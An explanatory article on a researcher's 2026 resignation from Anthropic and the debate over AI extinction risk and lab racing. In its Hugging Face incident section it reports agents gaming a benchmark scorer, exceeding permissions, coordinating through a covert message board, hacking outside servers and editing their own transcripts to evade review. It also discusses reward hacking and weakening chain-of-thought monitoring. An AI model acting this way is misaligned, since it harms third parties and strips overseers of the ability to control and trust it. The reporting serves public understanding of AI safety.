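# Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the debate over AI extinction risk, September to December 2026

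## Who is Jacob Coxon, and what had happened before he resigned?

Jacob Coxon is a British artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons that evening in a seven-post thread on X. He had spent three years helping to train large AI models, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic, the maker of Claude. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Within a day, two Anthropic employees had publicly agreed with much of what he wrote. By 13 September the thread had 169 million views, according to the technology blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Some reports date the thread to 9 September because Coxon posted it from California after midnight Coordinated Universal Time.

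### Coxon's career

Coxon was 27 when he left Anthropic. He studied mathematics at Cambridge before moving into AI, according to a TIME interview that The Bhutanese republished as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) describes him as a core contributor to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's most widely used models. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by Queally (2026), that he moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety work. He found that work earnest, but came to think that no company could responsibly build AI as powerful as OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to make.

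A week before he resigned, Coxon moved within Anthropic from training models to researching how to make them safer. After the move, he still had what he called a "feeling of impending doom", according to Free Press Journal.

Accounts of how long Coxon worked at Anthropic conflict. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he says he worked there for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, which happens after six months' service. By that account, he would have joined in early May. TechSpot (2026) reports that he worked at OpenAI from July 2023 until July 2026, which would leave between six and ten weeks at Anthropic. But if he had joined in July, his shares would have vested in January, about four months after he quit, not two. The May date is better supported because his own figures are consistent and come from him directly. TechSpot's starting date of July 2023 does fit his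 statement that he had spent three years in the two jobs.

### How companies train AI models

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In this stage, a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in a vast body of text and other data. Anthropic says its pretraining team runs the huge training jobs that give Claude its core knowledge and capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

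In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to high scores. Companies use RL to turn a text predictor into an agent, a model that carries out long tasks using software tools. A well-known weakness of RL is that the grader can only reward what it measures. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an old example of what researchers call reward hacking, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle round hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race.

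Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and society intend. Reward hacking is a small failure of alignment. The larger worry is that people might be unable to correct a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, if it had the wrong goals.

Recursive self-improvement would bring that point closer. It means AI doing the research that produces stronger AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. Parts of this were already company policy when Coxon arrived at Anthropic. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in May 2026 the company hired Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, partly to help launch a team that would use Claude to accelerate pretraining research. Coxon, whose field was pretraining research, joined that same month, according to the dates he gave.

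### What a pretraining researcher sees

A pretraining researcher learns early how strong the next model is likely to be, because the job is to make models stronger and measure the result. Evidence about how a model behaves under pressure to finish a task comes mostly from RL and from tests that other teams run on the nearly finished model. Coxon was therefore better placed to judge how fast capabilities were growing than to audit either company's safeguards. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was concerned that a company under pressure to race would end up skipping steps in its oversight.

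He did have experience in safety research, though, as an author of an OpenAI paper on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which most of the internal connections are zero. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest "circuit", or set of parts, that could still do the task. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with comparable pretraining performance. When the researchers disabled a circuit's parts and left the rest of the network alone, the model did much worse at the task. This is useful groundwork for inspecting AI systems from the inside, but it covered simple behaviours and is a long way from checking a frontier model's goals.

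Coxon also used the models every day and talked to the people who tested them. He told Axios that models recognising when they are being tested was once science fiction and is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". According to the TIME interview in The Bhutanese, he discussed his decision with many colleagues before leaving. He is a direct witness to what colleagues believed and said. He said staff at Anthropic debated the risks openly, while OpenAI was more guarded, partly because leaks there discouraged frank discussion.

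### The Hugging Face incident

Coxon told TIME that no single breakthrough made him leave. He had concluded that "things are speeding up" and that "they're not under control". His main example of the lack of control was from July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

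OpenAI dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, during RL training runs for research models that it did not intend to release. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. In many of them, OpenAI had not enabled internet access or contact with other agents. But the agents could install software from a shared internal store, and they found that they could leave files there for one another, so they used it as a message board. Later they found that they could also use the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know what the message board was or why it mattered. Their staff rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the message board, and testing resumed.

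The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. An agent must break into software through a specified flaw and bring back a string of data, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than it applies to public products because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were impossible. The agents rarely gave up on them. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on it were among those 198.

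They then began looking for a way to cheat. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving anything. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of attempts to learn more about the scorer and fool it. Agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, chained several security flaws, and gained control of a number of the company's servers. From 13 July they turned back to OpenAI's own network and eventually took administrator control of a research cluster. None of this raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

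Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another paused over the harm the attack might do, until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. An OpenAI security alert flagged odd activity on 19 July, staff linked it to the intrusion the next day, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI first said that internal agents had broken into Hugging Face on their own to steal the solutions to a benchmark. People outside the company imagined that one or two agents were involved. OpenAI amended its account over the following weeks. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists the changes, including an admission that the agents had made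 limited use of four accounts on outside services and a statement that Astra, OpenAI's next major model, was not involved.

The full scale became known on 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report and METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, published its own. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent acted as an organiser and handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

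METR also revised the account of the agents' motive. The agents seemed to be trying to understand the scorer more than to steal an answer key. OpenAI's report still lists the search for solutions online as a main driver, but it too describes agents that continued for days after they had the correct flag, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

The agents also researched ways to alter the transcripts of their own actions, and they had succeeded somewhere in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, always on a small scale. This bears on whether companies can supervise such systems at all, because companies read those transcripts to find out what their agents did.

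METR's report describes the limits of its evidence at length. OpenAI defined the period under study and could redact non-public material. The investigators had so much data that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR also says that, while negotiating the edits, it considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in again, but it stands by its conclusions.

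OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". To Coxon, it made the escape of an AI system from human control seem plausible and perhaps urgent. The record partly supports that view. The agents got through technical barriers that OpenAI had thought adequate, they cooperated without permission, and nobody at the company understood what was happening for more than a week. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI had deliberately loosened the safeguards. Neither report describes agents that set out to harm people or gain lasting power, although OpenAI found that some had strayed from their own tasks and begun collecting access and credentials for the group's general use.

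### Incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere

Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Anthropic and OpenAI announced about a week apart that their models had left test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring. In at least some of the incidents Anthropic reported, the agents had escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, as OpenAI's had. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies and had asked them to log such events routinely and open the worst to independent investigation. A Meta model had also reached the internet without its developers' permission.

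These events were especially awkward for Anthropic, because former OpenAI staff had founded it in 2021 and presented it as the more careful company. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the company's year up to June. In January, chief executive Dario Amodei warned of a serious challenge to civilisation. In February, the company dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing stronger models. In April, a version of its Mythos model escaped a controlled sandbox, and in June the White House used national security powers to force two Anthropic models offline worldwide.

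### The July letter and the weeks before the resignation

In July, before Coxon spoke out, employees of several frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models, signed an open letter asking the US government to support a mechanism that would help to "deliberately pace" AI development. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports more than 1,100 signatories. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports more than 1,300, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Both articles appeared on 9 September, and the lower figure may be older.

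The letter's signatories appealed to the government, although each could have lobbied their own employer. A company that slows down alone risks handing the lead to a less cautious rival, and many people at the labs regard that as worse than carrying on. The letter asked the government for a way out of this problem, but the government had shown little interest. Days before Coxon resigned, President Trump was still describing AI as a contest with China that the United States had to win.

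OpenAI had delayed its largest RL runs after the Hugging Face incident, but on 28 August it started training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, by then its most capable public release. It told reporters about this on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned. A day or two earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published an essay calling a race towards recursive self-improvement risky. Pachocki wanted the companies to slow down voluntarily and to be bound by common rules, but he also believed that more powerful AI would be needed to make later AI safe. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, which gave them a strong commercial reason to keep releasing better models.

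### Main events, September to December 2026

- 8 September: Coxon resigns from Anthropic and posts his thread.
- 9 September: Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, writes that Coxon "is correct". Coxon tells Axios that he left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested. Senator Bernie Sanders says he will introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.
- By 13 September: Amodei says that he agrees with Coxon more than he disagrees, and publishes a plan of his own, as paddo records.
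- 29 September: President Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement.
- 9 October: Anthropic discloses further cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.
- 26 October: Anthropic files publicly for its share sale, as Fortune reported that month in an article on the company's dual-class share structure.
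- 24 November: Axios reports, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at the two companies no longer think their strongest internal models can be released safely.

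## What did his resignation thread argue?

In a thread of fewer than 350 words, Coxon argued that AI will soon be powerful enough to kill everyone, that the people building it know this, and that their reason for carrying on does not justify the risk. The extinction claim drew the most attention, but Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* identifies the central issue as the race between companies, which Coxon thinks could end with an AI that nobody can control.

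### The seven posts

In the first post, Coxon announced his resignation and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. In the second, he wrote that he expected there would soon be "superhuman systems" that could hack anything, transform any field overnight and "acquire real power and resources". He said everyone had already seen progress in each of these areas and that it was not slowing.

In the third post, Coxon wrote that AI developers believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt. If anything, he wrote, many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press and admit their fear in private. He added that no other human activity is as dangerous.

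In the fourth post he addressed the obvious question of why people at these companies were still building the technology if they believed this. He said many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized" what was at stake. People at Anthropic, he said, understood it well but were racing to build it first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

Coxon rejected that reasoning in the fifth post. He called it "a hubristic gamble" to accept the race and enter the "endgame", the final stretch before superintelligence. He also objected to launching such a gamble from "a private company's Slack", its internal messaging app. He thought anyone who tries to "speedrun alignment", or solve it as fast as possible, should have "extraordinary confidence" that there is no better option.

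In the sixth post, the most hopeful of the thread, Coxon was optimistic about coordination and thought that warning shots like the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American companies more feasible. He was less confident about preventing a global race, and thought that preventing one might require measures with serious drawbacks, "such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

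In the last post, Coxon asked researchers at the labs whether they wanted to start an RL run on a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He also asked whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. In a TIME interview republished by The Bhutanese, he described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues, who had accepted the race and were trying to do their own part of it safely.

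### The argument step by step

The thread combines what Coxon observed, what he heard from colleagues, predictions and moral judgements. Each needs a different kind of check.

| Step in the argument | Kind of claim | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is improving fast and is not slowing | Observation | The same kinds of test, repeated on successive models |
| AI will soon be superhuman and able to gain real power | Forecast | Time, and until then tests of hacking, research and long unsupervised work |
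| AI developers believe that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Report of others' beliefs | Signed statements and anonymous staff surveys |
| Executives admit to more fear in private than in public | Observation, from private conversations | Internal messages, sworn testimony or the executives' own confirmation |
| No other human activity is as dangerous | Forecast | Comparable estimates for nuclear war and engineered pandemics |
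| Many people at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes | Report of others' beliefs | A staff survey |
| Anthropic races because it trusts nobody else | Report of others' beliefs | The company's policies and public statements |
| Racing requires extraordinary confidence, and a private company should not make the choice | Value judgement | No measurement; people can compare it with the rules they accept for other dangerous industries |
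| American companies could agree to slow down | Forecast | Whether they sign an agreement and keep it |
| Preventing a global race may take a temporary ban | Forecast | Whether milder measures work |

The evidence for fast progress is good. Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself* tracked the length of software tasks that the company's models could complete about half the time. The figure rose from four minutes of human work in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours a year after that. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had sought the result for decades. According to The Bhutanese, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours.

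The forecast in the second post goes further than this evidence. A large group of agents can finish a mathematical proof in days because it needs no laboratory, factory or patient. Other fields have delays that intelligence does not remove. Anthropic notes in the same essay that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. "Any field overnight" is therefore an exaggeration, even if AI progress continues at its present speed. But Coxon's argument depends on AI systems being able to gain power faster than people can stop them, which does not require every field to change overnight.

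The claim about developers' beliefs is easier to confirm, but it is less informative than it looks. Coxon wrote that developers think AI "could" kill everyone, but he gave neither a probability nor the share of developers who think so. People who put the risk at 1% or at 50% could both agree with that statement. Colleagues at Anthropic confirmed the general claim within a day, but could not confirm what particular executives had told Coxon in private.

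His description of OpenAI has the weakest support. He told TIME that many more people there were in it "just for money" or had not thought about the stakes. But he also said that OpenAI's guarded culture made its executives' true views harder to discern, so he was less well placed to judge them. One of the most senior, Pachocki (2026), had just published *An Alien Mind*, which recalls a night in 2023 when early results on reasoning models convinced him that he would live to see machines much smarter than people. He and a colleague stayed at the office trying to take this in and wondering how to alert others. The essay does not refute Coxon, who said "many" and not "all", but it is evidence against his description and makes it hard to explain OpenAI's behaviour by its leaders' ignorance of the stakes.

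### What Coxon did not claim

Coxon leaked no documents and revealed no concealed wrongdoing, although an Axios headline called him a whistleblower. According to Gizmodo, he acknowledged that he was not exposing secrets about what industry leaders believe. He did not allege in the thread that either company broke the law or falsified a safety test. He asked researchers to call for different conditions but did not ask them to resign.

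Coxon considers Anthropic's safety efforts genuine, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by CTV News. The Next Web summarised his complaint as being that the safety work is inadequate to the pressure on it. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told WIRED Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI.

That praise seems to conflict with the first post, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The two statements are consistent if he objects to any company, however careful, joining the race to build superintelligence under these conditions. If that is his view, neither evidence of Anthropic's diligence nor a safety lapse there would by itself settle whether he is right.

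### Anthropic's case for racing

Anthropic argues for staying in the race in its published policy. In February it dropped a commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, identifies the main justification for the change as a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on what every developer does and no single developer can control it.

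The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out the reasoning. If one developer paused to add protections while others continued without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter in February, saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company alone to stop training models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

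Coxon's paraphrase is therefore roughly fair, although harsher than the original. He wrote that people at Anthropic believe no one else will act responsibly. According to the policy, a world in which careless rivals pull ahead "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show when this reasoning works. Nobody has measured these risks, and the example uses them only to make the logic visible. Suppose there are two companies, one more careful than the other, and that the chance of catastrophe is:

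- 15% if both race;
- 20% if only the less careful company races;
- 5% if both hold back.

In its simplest form, Anthropic's argument is that the careful company should race too if the rival will race whatever happens, because doing so lowers the risk from 20% to 15%. The company might lower the risk by developing better safety methods or by having some influence over how others use the technology.

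Now suppose that the careful company's decision affects the rival. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back if the careful company does. The risk from holding back, in percentage points, is then:

5*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 − 15*p*

Racing carries a risk of 15, on the assumption that the rival always races if the careful company does. Holding back is safer when:

20 − 15*p* < 15

15*p* > 5

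*p* > 1/3

So the careful company should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will follow is more than one in three. At *p* = 1/2, for instance, holding back gives a risk of 12.5%, compared with 15% from racing. Holding back can be the better choice even if the rival is untrustworthy and probably won't follow, because in this example mutual restraint reduces the risk enough to justify some chance of being left behind.

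The threshold depends heavily on the numbers. It equals the extra risk from leaving the race to the rival, divided by the difference in risk between the rival racing alone and both holding back. Here that is (20 − 15)/(20 − 5), or one third. If the rival racing alone carried a risk of 30%, the threshold would rise to 60%, and racing would be easier to defend. At 16%, it would fall to about 9%.

Anthropic's presence could make the race worse by pushing its rival to train faster and test less. If the risk were 12% with the rival racing alone, below the 15% when both race, the careful company should hold back even if the rival would never follow. Anthropic's case depends on its safety work and example doing more good than the added competition does harm. Coxon did not discuss this possibility in the thread, but it follows from his worry that competition leads companies to skip steps.

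### Would a rival hold back?

Coxon and Anthropic differ mainly over *p*. Coxon thought that agreement between American companies had become more feasible. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" and that this could help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, people at Anthropic underestimate *p* and therefore overestimate the case for racing.

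In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. In the worked example, the careful company could make a similar conditional offer, racing on unless the rival agrees to stop with it. If the rival accepts with the same probability *p*, the risk is 5*p* + 15(1 − *p*), or 15 − 10*p*. That is lower than the risk from racing unconditionally whenever *p* is above zero, and lower than the risk from stopping alone unless the rival is certain to follow. Stopping first makes sense only if it is much more likely than an offer to persuade the rival.

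Coxon did not ask Anthropic to stop alone, so the two sides' stated positions are close. But a conditional offer has no effect until somebody accepts it, and acceptance depends on verification. Anthropic explained that verification is difficult because developers can conceal a training run far more easily than a state can conceal a missile silo, the hardware has many ordinary uses, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. The essay cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that states can verify an agreement about a dangerous technology, but adds that such verification systems took decades to build.

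Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the offer was a genuine call to slow down. Nolan pointed out that Anthropic published it about a week after filing confidentially for its share sale, and said that a coordinated pause seemed unlikely with such sales approaching at three of the main labs.

Evidence from the week of the resignation is mixed on whether OpenAI would be a plausible partner in an agreement. Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes, and that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That makes OpenAI a more plausible partner than the rival in Kaplan's argument. OpenAI had also delayed its largest training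 runs that summer, which suggested that it could hold back, if only briefly. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused the company of working to defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits, a kind of check that an agreement would need.

An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would also leave out other companies and other countries. On the day Coxon posted his thread, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause", because China would not. A single value of *p* cannot describe both American and Chinese companies, since an American company might follow Anthropic's example while a Chinese one did not. Coxon himself was hopeful about American labs but doubtful about the global race.

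### Who may take the gamble?

Even if both sides agreed on *p*, they could still disagree about whether to race. In the worked example, a company that wants the lowest risk needs only its best estimate of *p*. If that estimate is 25%, the risk is 16.25% if the company holds back and 15% if it races, so it should race, however unsure it is of the estimate. Coxon's standard for racing was much higher. He wanted "extraordinary confidence" that nothing better was available.

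That standard comes from a moral view about risks that a few people impose on everybody else, not from the arithmetic. Most people accept something like it in other fields. For example, a company that wants to open a nuclear plant has to satisfy a regulator, not just itself, that the plant will do more good than harm. On this view, Anthropic has no right to act alone even if its estimate of the odds is correct.

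Anthropic could reply that holding back is also a gamble with other people's lives. If the rival does not hold back too, the risk in the example rises to 20%, and the public never consented to that either. This reply would persuade someone who counts only expected deaths, but someone who thinks a company is more responsible for dangers it creates than for dangers it fails to prevent would side with Coxon.

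Letting outsiders decide also has a practical advantage. The argument for racing applies only to the more careful company, and each company judges its own carefulness. If both believe they are the more careful one, both will conclude that they lower the risk by racing, and the risk will be 15% when it could have been 5%. An outside body with authority over both companies could prevent this without deciding which one deserved more trust.

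Anthropic accepts much of this in principle. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that third parties governing all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to apply its safety recommendations across the industry. The disagreement is over what the company may do before such a body exists. The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations, and both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that had helped to double the pace of AI progress:

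- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

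Neither commitment covers the situation Coxon described, a close race against a less careful rival. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

### The temporary ban

Coxon mentioned a ban in half a sentence, as one example of the costly actions that preventing a global race "may" require. Huamani also reads it as a measure that might eventually prove necessary. As Coxon worded it, the ban would stop developers from making models more capable, but they could still sell existing models and do safety research.

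He did not say how long it should last, who would enforce it or what would end it. Fortune (2026) complained that posts like his leave the public anxious and "unsure what to do next". That is a fair criticism of the thread, because Coxon asked only researchers at the labs to act. In interviews over the next two days, he suggested that the leading companies take a smaller first step by agreeing not to speed up recursive self-improvement. Amodei soon published a more detailed plan for slowing down.

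Whether a ban could work depends on the missing details. Anthropic wrote that any credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A ban on improving capabilities would also need to define improvement. Companies can make a model more useful by training it further, giving it better tools or letting it work longer on each problem, and some of these changes would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a large training run.

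Coxon praised *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues that describes a better course in detail. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China reach a verified deal that bans runaway self-improvement. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade in which people work on alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. The scenario gives one example of the "better trajectories" in the fifth post. It assumes that the two governments can reach and verify such a deal, which Anthropic and the Treasury secretary doubted.

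## Do people inside the labs share his fear?

Some senior people at both companies share his fear, although it is unclear how many of their colleagues do. Coxon had written, without giving odds, that AI developers think AI "could" kill everyone. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His reply helped spread the thread far beyond the industry because he was a current employee whose job was safety.

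### Replies from Anthropic staff

Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He gave the percentage as his own estimate, not a company forecast. In the rest of the post, which The Next Web quotes, he credited Anthropic with a sincere effort but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on the way to one. He confirmed Coxon's account of developers' beliefs without accepting that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly.

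He later clarified that he considered the risk from existing models "low" but was worried that AI might soon improve itself to the point where it threatened humanity, according to a BBC News report carried by Nairobi Law Monthly. He did not spell out how such a system would attack people.

Hubinger had held these views for some time. He adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted under the name evhub (2025), from a document he had written for colleagues at Anthropic. He thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned". He wrote that choosing between the values that Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each reach on ideal reflection would be a close call, but he would probably pick Claude's. He was still very worried about future models.

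Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, also replied to Coxon, in a personal capacity. He wrote that developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years. Newport quotes this passage in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Benthall (2026) objected in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that it is hard to say what would count as similarly bad. Unlike Hubinger's "kill all humans", the phrase might cover a future in which people survive but permanently lose control.

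According to Nolan, Marks said companies keep building because they fear less responsible competitors and because they face commercial pressure. In his thread, Coxon gave only the first reason as Anthropic's motive. If commercial pressure matters too, an agreement among rivals would remove only part of the incentive to race.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". This is weaker support than Hubinger's because Benton's statement includes no probability and leaves room for disagreement on details.

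### Views at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his essay on 6 September, two days before Coxon's thread. He did not estimate the risk of extinction. He wrote that he strongly expected progress to continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, and that he was "concerned no one is prepared for the consequences". He also expected some AI agents to pursue their own objectives and to get people to cooperate through bargaining, trickery or blackmail.

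Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the company's board and safety committee on 9 September. That week he warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). If developers build superintelligence without better alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it" (Axios, 2026, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*), and most people could then die.

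The July letter on pacing gives a rough idea of how far concern extends beyond the leadership. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed the letter, about a third of all the signatories. But the letter asked for tools to slow AI development, which a person might want without thinking extinction is at all likely. Some signatories may have been worried about cyberattacks, or about a few people gaining too much power.

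### Why they say alignment is unsolved

Hubinger's statement that there is no plan is easier to assess than his percentage, because researchers have explained what is missing. In his essay, Pachocki describes two main ways of training a model to behave well, both with serious weaknesses.

In the first, a grader, usually another AI, scores the model's actions against written principles during RL. This works well in ordinary cases, but the model has to apply what it learned to situations its training did not cover. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents followed a rule against "social engineering" (manipulating people to gain access to a system) but still broke into computers, against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

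In the second approach, developers add text that encourages good behaviour to the pretraining data, or steer the model towards the good behaviour already in that data. Later training can gradually undo this. A model trained hard enough on very difficult goals may learn to distort its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves them.

Because neither method is dependable, OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that this safeguard is becoming less reliable:

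- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other agents, much of which OpenAI has to supervise.
- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They can do more without writing any reasoning down.

Pachocki thinks these problems may be solvable. He says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that alignment may not improve as fast as general intelligence. He also doubts that researchers will soon have a good theory of how models generalise, at least without help from more powerful AI.

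OpenAI does plan to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment. Nolan reports that both companies hope stronger models will find ways to make later ones safe. So by "no plan", Hubinger probably means that nobody has a method they can show will work on a superintelligence. Marks similarly wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

The insiders' views on this question deserve considerable weight, because they know the methods first-hand and OpenAI's chief scientist reached much the same conclusion as safety researchers at its main rival. But their agreement does not show that the chance of extinction is 10%. The unsolved problem might be solved in time, or the systems that would make it deadly might take much longer to arrive.

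### What the companies said officially

Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press on 9 September. Two days later, Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Hubinger had not answered Scientific American's questions either. Amodei then replied under his own name and broadly agreed with Coxon.

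Anthropic had given its view as a company in an August safety report on its models. According to the BBC, the report found a low risk that the models would exploit or tamper with the systems of an organisation using them. Anthropic also thought the risk of catastrophic harm from AI that automates research and development was low, but it was "less confident in this assessment" than before because it saw "early signs of potential acceleration". This is compatible with Hubinger's estimate, since the report assessed current models and he was forecasting ten years ahead.

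Anthropic's explanation of its security incidents also became less reassuring. In July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, and said these were failures of operations more than of alignment. It put more emphasis on alignment in the week Coxon resigned, after it had found a fourth case. According to Hall, the company concluded that badly configured tests had made the break-ins possible, but that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to go ahead.

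OpenAI published Pachocki's essay on its website, which gives it more standing than a personal post. He wrote in it that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but that broader action was necessary. OpenAI's corporate account had also shared the July letter with what looked like an endorsement, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Amodei's signature appeared on the letter soon after publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was not among the signatories when the blog covered it, but he said in an interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

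### What an extinction estimate means

An extinction estimate is a person's own probability that AI will kill all humans within a stated period. Researchers often call a similar but looser figure "p(doom)", which may also cover lesser catastrophes. Unlike an airline's crash rate, an extinction estimate is a judgement, because there is no record of earlier superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. Human survival to 2036 would do little to show whether 10% or 0.1% was the better estimate, since people who gave either figure would have expected it.

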